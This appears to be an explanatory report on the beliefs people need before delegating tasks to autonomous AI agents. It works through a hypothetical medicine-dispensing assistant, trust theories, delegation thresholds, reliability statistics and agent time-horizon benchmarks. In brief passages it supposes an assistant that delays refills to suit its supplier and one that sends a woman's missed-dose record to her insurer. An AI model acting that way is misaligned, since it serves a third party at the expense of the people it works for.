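# What people must believe before they delegate tasks to autonomous machines

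## What delegating a task to a machine involves

Delegating a task to an autonomous machine means giving a device or program a piece of work, along with some of the choices it requires, to carry out without a person approving each step. People already do this when they ask a software agent to fix a bug in a program, shop online or compile a report. They take a risk because the result matters to them and they will not be watching when the machine chooses its next step. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have written about when that risk is worth taking, but they do not always mean the same thing by "autonomy", "trust" or "reliance", so these terms need defining first.

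In a hypothetical case, an older woman lives alone and takes eight medicines a day. Her daughter, who lives two hours away, installs a software assistant connected to a pill dispenser, a speaker and the pharmacy's ordering system. The assistant releases each dose, orders refills, decides when to call a nurse, and answers questions such as whether she can take a particular painkiller with her blood thinner.

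### Tools, automation and autonomous systems

The woman could manage with a plastic pill box, which is a tool. It does nothing until she opens it, and she makes all the decisions. A dispenser on a timer is fixed automation. It acts without her, but someone set every step in advance, so it will release the morning tablets at eight even if she is in hospital. The assistant's goal is to keep her supplied and correctly dosed, and its steps depend on what happens. It can try another pharmacy if the first has run out. If she complains of dizziness, it can ask a question, wait an hour or ring the nurse.

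An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. "Chooses" here means that the system's own processing, rather than a person or a fixed script, determines the next step. It doesn't imply that the system has a mind.

Other writers use broader or narrower definitions. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later research often starts from, defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". The timer and the assistant both fit this definition, which is one reason old findings about autopilots are still relevant to new software. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 is much stricter. It is quoted in *autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the German research institute bidt, as saying that an autonomous system can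 modify its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention or oversight. The medicine assistant would not qualify, and the daughter would not want it to, since she does not want it to move on to her mother's bank account.

"AI agent", the usual name for autonomous software built on a language model, also has no universally accepted definition, according to *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French data protection authority. The OECD compared 18 sources in February 2026. All 18 mention objectives and outputs, and most mention autonomy, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*.

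Autonomy also comes in degrees, which the designers choose. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At higher levels the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver, and finally an observer. The same assistant, with the same software and pharmacy access, could operate at any of these levels. It might propose each refill and wait for the daughter's reply, or order refills itself and send her a monthly summary.

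Autonomy is therefore different from both skill and safety. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a crude one can run unattended for months. European machinery law defines autonomous mobile machinery partly as having all its essential safety functions in place without an operator, but bidt objects that a machine would then stop being "autonomous" the moment one of those functions failed. It would be more natural to say that the machine was no longer safe. Calling the medicine assistant autonomous means that it works with little supervision, not that it works well.

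### Open and closed delegation

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) describes delegation as a case where one agent needs or likes an action of another and includes it in its own plan. This closely fits what the daughter does when she installs the assistant. Her plan is for her mother to go on living at home. She has stopped handling the refills herself, but they are still part of that plan, and it now fails if they do not arrive.

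In this report, to delegate is to make another agent's action part of one's own plan, so that one depends on its result. This definition is deliberately minimal and requires no agreement between the two. Falcone and Castelfranchi count it as "weak" delegation when someone exploits what another agent was going to do anyway, and they allow that the other agent may have no mind. "Strict" delegation adds an explicit agreement, in which the delegated agent knows that someone is relying on it and accepts the task. In organisations, delegation usually also passes powers and duties to the subordinate along with the work, a contrast that Castelfranchi himself draws in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegating to an AI agent as including a transfer of authority, responsibility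 and accountability. Whether a machine can take on a duty is disputed, so this report uses the minimal definition, which does not assume an answer.

How much the delegator hands over depends on how they specify the task. In closed delegation, the delegator fixes every step and the trustee only carries them out, as in "release one white tablet at eight". In open delegation, the delegator specifies a result and lets the trustee decide how to achieve it, as in "see that she never runs out". Most real instructions fall between the two.

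A delegator can also leave open when to act. Falcone and Castelfranchi give the form "If it is the case, then does x", where the delegated agent has to work out for itself what "the case" is. "Call the nurse if she misses two doses in a row" states the condition exactly, while "Call the nurse if she seems to need one" leaves the agent to make the difficult judgement of whether she needs a nurse. "Call the nurse if she is confused" names a test, but the agent needs discretion to apply it, and Falcone and Castelfranchi count such cases as open delegation too.

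A delegator often leaves a task open because she cannot specify it, since doing it well takes local and up-to-date knowledge that she lacks. The daughter does not know on Sunday what her mother will feel like on Thursday. If she could write down the right response to every symptom, a timer and a list would be enough. Openness makes the assistant useful, but an agent that can solve problems and choose between alternatives is less likely to do exactly what the delegator had in mind.

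When people give instructions in ordinary language, they can easily overlook how much they are delegating. Agents built on language models accept vague instructions, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that this gives them more discretion over how they carry out the task. A daughter who tells an agent to "keep on top of Mum's tablets" delegates dozens of decisions, most of which she has never thought about. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) calls delegation "too open" when it permits or obliges the trustee to make choices and plans that are beyond its abilities.

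Even a capable trustee may not do exactly what the delegator asked. Suppose the daughter tells the assistant to reorder a branded blood-pressure tablet. It might order exactly that, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call literal help. It might order the tablet and also an inhaler that is running low (overhelp), or order the generic version of the same drug (critical help). Or it might order nothing because the records show that the doctor wants to stop the drug. This is "hyper-critical" help, in which the helper does not perform the task and instead serves an interest that the delegator had not considered. The daughter might have wanted any of these, or might be infuriated, and the last could hurt her mother if the records are wrong.

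Falcone and Castelfranchi treat checking the work as a separate action, which the delegator can keep, give to a third party, leave to the trustee or drop. The daughter can ring every evening, ask a neighbour to count the tablets, read the assistant's own log, or do none of these. A delegator who drops the checking or leaves it to the machine depends on the machine far more than one who still counts the tablets, even if both gave the same instruction.

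### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust involves a trustor (the one who trusts), a trustee (the person or thing trusted) and a task, so it makes little sense to ask whether the daughter trusts the assistant without saying what for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X". *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) makes the same point about software. Someone may trust a medical decision system for medical advice and have no reason to trust it for legal advice. The daughter may well trust the assistant to order refills but not to interpret a dizzy spell. Some philosophers object that this account leaves out a more basic, general sense of security that people have among others, but it suits machines because people give them particular jobs.

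The formula doesn't show that, in care, the person who decides to trust is often not the person who would be harmed by a mistake. In this case the daughter is the trustor, but it is her mother who takes the tablets.

In the best-known definition, Lee and See define trust in a machine as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a piece of automation. Someone who was certain of the outcome, or had nothing to lose by it, would not need to trust the machine. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a paper on military AI, instead defines trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish its tasks. A person could have that confidence in a chess program with nothing at stake. Lee and See's definition includes vulnerability,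 the reason people worry about delegation. It leaves out the trustee's motives, however, and philosophers dispute whether an attitude that doesn't depend on motives amounts to more than reliance.

Lee and See chose to define trust as an attitude. Earlier researchers had defined it as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being exposed to someone else's actions. Lee and See sort these definitions using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour. Separating the two helps us avoid inferring trust from use, since the daughter might cancel the assistant because she no longer trusts it or because it costs too much.

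Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. Whether the assistant deserves trust for a given task does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will happen or work, which a person can do while still having doubts.

Any one of the three can occur without the other two:

- **Trust alone.** The daughter sees a demonstration and is convinced. In fact the assistant misreads certain labels. Her mother goes into hospital before anyone switches it on, so nobody ever relies on it. Lee and See mention operators in a similar position, who trust their automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it.
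- **Trustworthiness alone.** The assistant works very well, but the mother wants nothing to do with it. She unplugs it and goes back to her pill box.
- **Reliance alone.** The assistant has already skipped doses, and the daughter knows it. No carer is free this week, so she arranges the week around it anyway and worries.

That last case is common enough outside the home. Duenser and Douglas note that people may have to use technology at work even when they do not trust its developers. High usage is therefore weak evidence that users trust a product, and even weaker evidence that they should trust it.

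The daughter's trust is calibrated when it matches what the assistant deserves on a given task. Trusting it more than it deserves is overtrust, and trusting it less is undertrust. She can easily do both at once, by double-checking every refill while never asking how the assistant decides about the nurse.

### What makes the task human-centred

A task is human-centred when its success depends on a person's needs, welfare or rights. Managing medicines is human-centred because even if every tablet arrives on time, the job has gone badly if the woman taking them grows too drowsy to cook. Moving boxes around a warehouse is not, although people can get hurt there, because the job is done when the boxes are in the right place.

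Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that affect how safely anyone can delegate it, and several of them make the medicine assistant's task harder to delegate safely. One is verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result. The daughter can count tablets, but she will struggle to tell whether an answer about side effects was right for her mother. Another is reversibility. She can cancel a refill, but she can't undo a six-hour delay in calling the nurse. The task also requires a good deal of private information, and the mother partly decides what counts as success, since she may prefer some pain to a foggy head.

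Because the daughter cannot check or undo much of what the assistant does, she has to rely on what she believes about it. She needs to believe that it is reliable, meaning that it will do what is required at every dose, in her mother's actual home, for as long as her mother depends on it. She also needs to believe that it is competent, meaning that it has the abilities the task needs and can recognise a question or symptom that is beyond it. Finally, she needs to believe that it has the right priorities, so that when her mother's safety, her mother's wishes and the supplier's revenue conflict, it will put the right one first.

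## The beliefs behind a decision to delegate

The daughter's three beliefs, about reliability, competence and priorities, condense a longer list in a 2000 paper by Castelfranchi and Falcone, who worked on cognitive modelling at Italy's National Research Council. They call trust the mental counterpart of delegation, meaning the structure of beliefs and goals that leads a person to delegate. *Trust Theory* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2010) later widened the account to cover feelings and institutions, but the 2000 paper contains the parts that matter for a single decision to delegate.

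### Seven beliefs about a trustee

| Belief | What the daughter has to believe | Does the trustee need a mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The assistant can keep her mother supplied and correctly dosed | No |
| Disposition | It will actually do so | No |
| Dependence | She needs the assistant, or is better off relying on it | No |
| Fulfilment | Her mother will get the right tablets, thanks to the assistant | No |
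| Willingness | It has decided to do the job and intends to do it | Yes |
| Persistence | It will stick to that intention, and no serious conflict will change its mind | Yes |
| Self-confidence | It knows that it can do the job | Yes |

Castelfranchi and Falcone allow that a trustee may have no goals or beliefs of its own, but their paper deals only with trustees that have them. The last column is therefore an inference from their definitions.

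The first four beliefs make sense even for a dispenser on a timer. A user can believe that it can release tablets, that it will release them at eight, that the household is better off with it, and that the tablets will arrive. The two researchers' *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998), on systems made up of several software agents, starts with this kind of reliance on objects and tools and builds up to trust based on morality and reputation. With a simple device, disposition hardly differs from competence, because a working timer that can release the tablets at eight does release them. The assistant can do many other things at eight, so the daughter has to ask separately whether it can ring the nurse and whether it will.

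The daughter's dependence belief is about her own situation, and it can be wrong. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) distinguishes objective dependence, which exists whether or not anyone knows about it, from the dependence people believe exists. A person with a false belief may rely on an incapable agent for something she could have done herself. The daughter may feel sure that she cannot manage without the assistant when the pharmacy would deliver the tablets sorted by day. She can also hold the fulfilment belief without trusting the assistant, if she is certain that her mother will get her tablets only because a neighbour looks in every morning.

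Whether the last three beliefs apply to the assistant depends on what counts as an intention. The 2022 paper defines agents, including artificial ones, partly by their beliefs, goals and intentions. On that usage, a program that stores a goal and selects steps towards it intends to do the job, so all seven beliefs apply. Someone who thinks that only a mind can intend anything will say that only the first four apply.

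The daughter can install the assistant without settling this, because willingness, persistence and self-confidence each have a counterpart in behaviour. For willingness, she can ask whether the assistant has taken on the refills as a standing task or only replied politely when she mentioned them. For persistence, she can ask whether it will still order them after a software update, or after her mother has told it to stop nagging. Self-confidence needs more adjustment. Castelfranchi and Falcone remark that it is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself, but with software, overconfidence is often the bigger worry. If the assistant answers every drug question in the same assured tone, she can't tell which answers to check, so she needs its estimate of its own abilities to be accurate as well as confident.

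### Trust in the assistant and trust in its circumstances

Even if the assistant does everything right, the tablets may not come because the pharmacy has run out, the broadband fails, or the mother is in the garden when the speaker calls her. Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust in the trustee's own powers internal trust, with competence and disposition at its core. External trust concerns whether circumstances will give the trustee the opportunity to act and whether anything will interfere.

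Trust in the assistant and trust in its surroundings can make up for each other. A mediocre assistant may be good enough in a flat with a good connection, a well-stocked pharmacy nearby and a neighbour on the landing, while a remote farmhouse needs a better one. In this theory, guarantees and surveillance change what a person has to trust, although people sometimes say they replace trust. A daughter who has the neighbour count the tablets needs less trust in the assistant and more in the neighbour.

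The boundary between internal and external factors is a little blurred. A shortage at the pharmacy is an external problem, but an assistant's ability to respond by trying another pharmacy is an internal strength. Part of trusting an agent is trusting it to handle difficult circumstances.

### The formula

Castelfranchi and Falcone combine the beliefs into a degree of trust between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

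willingness = intention × persistence

Each term measures how strongly the trustor believes something about the trustee. Opportunity is her belief that circumstances will let it act, ability is her belief that it can do the task, and willingness is her belief that it will do it. Because the terms are multiplied, one weak belief lowers the result even when the others are strong.

Suppose the job is to get the mother through a month without a missed or wrong dose. The daughter puts opportunity at 0.95, ability at 0.90, intention at 0.95 and persistence at 0.90. None of these invented figures looks alarming on its own. Multiplying intention by persistence gives a willingness of 0.855, and multiplying that by opportunity and ability gives a degree of trust of about 0.73. If she reads that as a probability, she should expect a missed or wrong dose in more than one month out of four.

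Now suppose she is considering a rival product with an ability of 0.99 and a willingness of 0.777. It has far more knowledge of drugs, but it loses track of standing instructions, or delays refills to bundle them into orders that suit the supplier. With the same opportunity, the result is again about 0.73 (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.777).

The two products need different repairs. A better drug database that raised the original assistant's ability from 0.90 to 0.99 would lift its total to about 0.80. The rival would gain almost nothing from a better database, since even perfect ability would raise its total only to 0.74. It needs something to keep it doing its task, such as an alarm that sounds when it misses a scheduled order, or a supplier with no stake in what it orders. If such measures raised its willingness to 0.95, its total would reach 0.89. If the rival's figures for opportunity and willingness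 were swapped, its total would still be 0.73, but the daughter should then pay for a backup internet connection rather than change the software.

Castelfranchi and Falcone make the same argument about human contractors. They recommend guarantees, rules and better infrastructure when the circumstances are the problem, but a client who doubts the contractor has to work on the contractor's motivation or competence.

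The inputs deserve some caution, because in the 2000 paper a single number expresses both how probable a fact seems and how far the trustor trusts the belief itself. Treating that number as a plain probability simplifies the theory. The number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, so a figure of 0.90 could come from a ten-minute demonstration or a year of pharmacy records. The two researchers count even belief without any evidence, which they call "faith", because they want to explain what people decide as well as what they ought to decide.

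### Are the factors independent?

Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the strengths of the various beliefs are independent, though their own discussion gives a reason to doubt this. They point out that someone who trusts a trustee's powers will also trust it to create opportunities and react to outside problems, so internal trust raises external trust. External trust can also affect internal trust, since thinking about the circumstances can make a person wonder whether the trustee could handle a particular difficulty.

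The result depends on the assumption that the failures are independent. If confusing conversations caused both the assistant's errors and its lapses, it would misread a symptom in the same months in which it forgot a refill. Ability and persistence, at 0.90 each, would then fail together, so the chance of getting both would be 0.90 instead of 0.81, and the daughter's total would rise from 0.73 to 0.81. With her four original figures, the true probability could lie anywhere between 0.70, if no two kinds of failure ever fell in the same month, and 0.90, if they overlapped as much as possible. Independence gives an answer near the bottom of that range, so assuming it is cautious here.

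It becomes dangerous when she counts on one part of the system to cover for another. Say the dispenser jams in 5 per cent of months, and the alarm that should report a jam fails in 5 per cent of months. If the failures are independent, both happen in one month in 400. If power cuts usually cause both, they could happen together in close to one month in 20.

The daughter can also count the same weakness twice. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* defines an agent's degree of ability as its probability of success given its characteristics and the context. If she measures ability this way in her mother's flat, on the patchy broadband there, her figure already allows for the broadband, so multiplying it by opportunity would penalise the assistant for it again.

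A careful daughter would answer each question assuming the previous answer was favourable. She would estimate how likely the assistant is to identify what to do if the connection holds, how likely it is to start if it has identified what to do, and how likely it is to keep going if it starts. She can multiply these probabilities whether or not the factors are independent, though they may be harder to estimate.

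### How much trust is enough

Whether she should delegate depends on what she stands to gain and lose, as well as on the total of 0.73. Banu, in *Whom Do We Trust?*, cites the sociologist James Coleman's condition that trust is rational when the potential gains exceed the potential losses and the other party is trustworthy. Castelfranchi and Falcone similarly compare the risk of failure with the expected value of success, and note that their full equation is more complex because it includes the alternatives to delegating. A simpler calculation than theirs is enough to illustrate the comparison.

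Let *p* be the probability that the assistant succeeds, *B* the benefit if it does, *L* the loss if it fails, and *S* the value of the daughter doing the job herself. On average, delegating is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. She should delegate if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*S* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*)

With *B* = 10, *L* = 40 and *S* = 5, the threshold is 45/50, or 0.9. At 0.73, delegating is worth about −3.5 and doing the job herself is worth 5, so she should keep the job or find a way to improve the odds.

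The same assistant can meet the threshold in a different household. Suppose the daughter cannot do the job this month and her mother would otherwise have to manage alone, an outcome the mother values at −10. Replacing *S* with −10 lowers the threshold to 30/50, or 0.6, which 0.73 exceeds. So someone can sensibly rely on an assistant that she knows is flawed. But a false belief in dependence can make the threshold too low. If the pharmacy would have delivered sorted tablets, the mother's real alternative was much better than −10, and she used the wrong figure when she decided to delegate.

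Checking lowers the threshold by reducing the loss. If a neighbour counts the tablets every evening and catches errors early, *L* might fall from 40 to 8. With *S* back at 5, the threshold is then 13/18, or about 0.72, which the assistant barely meets, and only if the neighbour's effort is left out of the calculation. If having the daughter do the job herself is worth as much as having the assistant succeed at it, the threshold is 1 and no fallible machine can meet it.

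The figures also have to include the mother's gains and losses. A value for *L* that covers only the daughter's inconvenience would be far too low. The mother might also put a higher value on *S*, because managing the tablets means her daughter rings every evening.

Better evidence about *p* takes time and money to gather. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise a trustor to stop looking when the next piece of evidence would be worth less to the decision than the time and money needed to get it. With a threshold of 0.9, another week's trial could be well worth running if her estimate is 0.88, but probably isn't if it is 0.5.

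The model also includes an "acceptable damage" threshold, because a person may refuse an option that could do too much damage, however unlikely the failure and however large the payoff. Suppose the daughter is deciding whether to let the assistant answer questions about mixing painkillers with the blood thinner. A wrong answer could kill her mother, so she sets *L* at 10,000. With *B* and *S* unchanged, she needs a *p* above about 0.9995. An assistant with a *p* of 0.9999 would meet that requirement, but if she will accept no loss above 1,000, she will still send those questions to the pharmacist.

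The cap makes more sense as a response to weak evidence than as a strict rule. Pharmacists and daughters also make fatal mistakes, so a strict cap would rule out every option she has. Hardly any household could tell an assistant that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 from one that is right 9,990 times, yet in this example only the first passes. When the decision depends on a difference she cannot measure, she has good reason to keep that part of the job away from the machine and delegate the refills.

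### Is trust anything more than a probability?

The threshold formula includes a probability but no term for trust. This fits the economist Williamson's view, in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), that calling a decision to accept a risk "trust" adds nothing to the analysis. He considered "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms and thought the word "trust" applied, if at all, only to family, friends and lovers. He argued that in business, friendly words like "trust" disguise calculation and mislead only naive people.

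Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the notion of trust is redundant if trust is simply a subjective probability. But they argue that the probability comes from a person's beliefs about the trustee, and that a theory without those beliefs cannot explain it. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's upbringing, character and morals, rather than for the probability that the boy will assault her. He has no interest in the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A probability alone cannot explain why some of these facts matter and others don't, or why training, a promise or a contract would change the odds. They add that someone who had only the number could do nothing useful to improve it.

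This is a good answer to anyone who considers only the overall probability, but a weaker one to an engineer, who can list the ways a dispenser might jam, estimate how likely each is, and work out which part to replace without mentioning trust. To go further, Castelfranchi and Falcone must rely on their claim that people facing the same overall probability may decide differently depending on whether the weakness lies in the trustee or in the circumstances. They support this claim with examples rather than experiments.

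The daughter does have a reason to treat an assistant that favours its supplier differently from a storm that cuts off the broadband, though it is one Williamson could accept. The storm doesn't tend to benefit anyone in particular, but the assistant errs in the same direction every month, and she may never notice because the tablets keep arriving. Her estimate of *p* is therefore likely to be worse when the weakness is in the assistant's priorities.

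### Two other ways to divide trust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reduce a large literature on trust at work to three qualities of the trustee. Ability means having the skills to be effective in a particular domain. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. The model also includes the trustor's propensity to trust, which matters most before the trustor knows anything about the trustee.

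Any of the three qualities can be present without the others. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who is able and honest but has no particular attachment to a junior employee. If the employee confides a mistake, the manager may use it to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A kind manager who lacks ability could do just as much harm to the employee's career. The medicine assistant could fail as the first manager does if it kept an accurate record of the mother's missed doses and sent it to her insurer.

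Predictability is not enough for someone to delegate a task. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and his staff will avoid bringing him any. Similarly, an assistant that orders the supplier's most expensive brand every time is predictable but unhelpful.

Lee and See looked for equivalents in machines. Their three bases of trust are performance, process and purpose, which Lee had proposed with Neville Moray in 1992. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended. A user can infer one from another, for instance a sound mechanism from a good record, or how the machine probably works from its designers' intentions.

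Trust that rests on only one basis tends to be fragile. If the daughter knows only that the assistant has given the right doses for three months, she has little basis for judging whether its first mistake is likely to happen again. She can judge this if she also knows how it reads labels. In practice, people may rely heavily on one basis. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process. Their ratings of trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. A high rating may therefore be weak evidence of what a user believes about the machine's purpose.

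Neither model lines up neatly with reliability, competence and priorities.

| Belief | Castelfranchi and Falcone | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Disposition, persistence, opportunity | Partly integrity | Performance |
| Competence | Competence, self-confidence | Ability | Performance, process |
| Priorities | Willingness, persistence | Benevolence, integrity | Purpose |

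Dependence and fulfilment do not appear in the table because neither describes the trustee alone. Dependence is about what alternatives the daughter has, and fulfilment is the conclusion she draws from everything else. Process is also hard to match to a single belief, since knowing how a system works could support any of the three.

Priorities correspond only loosely to the older terms, benevolence and purpose. Benevolence involves wanting something, and Mayer and colleagues defined trust for a trustee that the trustor perceives as acting with a will of its own. Purpose avoids that difficulty but refers to the designers' intentions. Even if the designers meant well and the daughter uses the assistant exactly as they intended, it may still complete a dangerous order instead of querying it. To judge its priorities, she has to know what it does when two aims conflict.

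Banu's account is a closer match. She considers competence, predictability and responsiveness together enough to judge someone trustworthy. Predictable people have a consistent record and reasons to do the job, and responsive people are willing to meet the needs of whoever is trusting them. Competence includes judgement as well as technical skill. Her example is a colleague with an impressive record who cannot adapt that expertise to the current project. An assistant might lack judgement in the same way if it knew every drug interaction and listed them all to a woman who only wanted to know whether she could take one painkiller tonight.

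Reliability is the hardest of these beliefs to classify. An earlier study by Mishra had listed it as one of four dimensions of trust between people. Mayer and colleagues treat a lack of it as damage to the trustee's perceived integrity, whereas Lee and See group it with ability under performance. Neither classification quite fits a machine. A worn-out dispenser motor is not a lapse of integrity, and it can stop an assistant whose knowledge of medicines is faultless. To allow for such a failure, the daughter needs to know how often these motors fail and after how many months of use.

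## Reliability: will it work every time it is needed?

*Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen, 2021) cites a standard engineering definition of reliability as the probability that an item can "perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time interval". Calling the medicine dispenser "98 per cent reliable" therefore means little unless someone also states what it has to do, under what conditions, and for how long. If its motor has a 98 per cent chance of getting through any one month, it has only about a 78 per cent chance of getting through a year, and less if it wears out with age.

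Software that makes decisions is harder to describe this way than a motor. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence that still applies. The daughter would have to decide, for instance, whether a tablet released forty minutes late counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy as a failure even if the final result is right, but they count it as a success when a system detects that it cannot support an answer and passes the question to a person.

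Reliability also differs from average accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. Suppose two assistants each answer 90 per cent of the mother's drug questions correctly. The first is always wrong about inhalers and right about everything else. The second is wrong at random, so it may tell her on Monday that a painkiller is safe and on Tuesday that it isn't. The first is more consistent, meaning it gives the same result when someone repeats the task under the same conditions. The daughter can work around its errors by sending inhaler questions to the pharmacist, but she can't do this with the second assistant because she can't predict which questions it will get wrong.

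Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change. For example, the pharmacy may start writing dates in a different format, or the mother may ask about "my water tablet" instead of naming the drug. An assistant can be perfectly consistent in the supplier's laboratory and still fail in either case.

### What a track record proves

Suppose the assistant releases tablets four times a day and has made no mistakes in 300 releases over 75 days. If it failed 1 per cent of the time, and each release were independent, the chance of 300 releases without a mistake would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A higher failure rate would make this record even less likely, so the daughter can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the 95 per cent upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*.

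One mistake in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. She would then need about 470 trials in all, with no second mistake, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

Rare failures take far more evidence to rule out. To show that a machine fails at most once in 100,000 trials, this household would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, which would take 205 years. In the earlier example about mixing painkillers with a blood thinner, the daughter needed a success rate above 0.9995. To establish that from experience alone, she would need about 6,000 correct answers in a row, which would take 115 years if her mother asks one such question a week.

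Tasks with many steps also require very high reliability at each step. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and any failure ruins the job, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 99 per cent chance of finishing, each step has to succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than this.

All these figures assume that the releases are independent trials, and the 300 clean ones may not be. The mother takes eight medicines, so if the assistant's mistakes come from misreading labels, the daughter has tested it on only eight labels, about 38 times each. After eight successes, the rate at which it misreads labels could still be as high as 31 per cent. The 300 releases would therefore give her good evidence about the present prescriptions but very little about a new one.

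A supplier with 1,000 such households could record 300,000 releases in 75 days, but the households would all run the same software. One bad update could affect all of them on the same morning, and no one could have predicted it from the earlier releases.

A second agent that checks the first can fail along with it, just as one power cut could stop both the dispenser and its alarm. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents.

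### What time horizons mean for a delegator

The best-known measure of how much work an AI agent can do by itself comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled contractors on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, and agents usually finish several times faster.

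In May 2026 METR put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The Forecasting Research Institute put the 80 per cent horizon at only 3 hours 6 minutes in June 2026, while the commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing 4 hours. An agent with these horizons has an even chance of completing a job that takes a person two working days, and even someone who delegates five jobs that each take a person a morning should expect one to fail.

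Few people would accept those odds for medicines. If the 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours and METR's type of curve still holds at high success rates, the 99 per cent horizon would be about 4 minutes using the institute's figure, or 10 minutes using Naam's. Both results are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

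The curve itself is also doubtful at that end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the AI than 2-minute tasks. In that range, a small change in the required success rate could change the horizon several-fold. The extrapolation therefore supports an estimate of minutes rather than hours, but nothing more precise. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the ones it publishes.

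A 50 per cent horizon also does not show how failures are distributed across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A person who knew which tasks the agent always completed could delegate those with some confidence, but the average alone does not identify them.

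A more basic problem for the medicine assistant is that a longer time horizon does not show how often it will fail at an easy task, which is what the daughter needs to know. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task. Similarly, a year of tablets is a short task repeated about 1,460 times.

Agents may perform much worse outside the test suite. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI, Naam estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long contractors who are new to each task take to finish it. Naam notes that an expert already familiar with the work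 might be up to ten times faster, but correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

METR has since changed its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is its November update, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models did better at coding, where a program can check the answer automatically. Much of the medicine assistant's work, such as deciding whether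 a dizzy spell calls for a nurse, can't be checked that way.

### Measuring consistency and predictability

Time horizons combine every kind of failure into one success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure each kind separately. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and changed bookings. The paper uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

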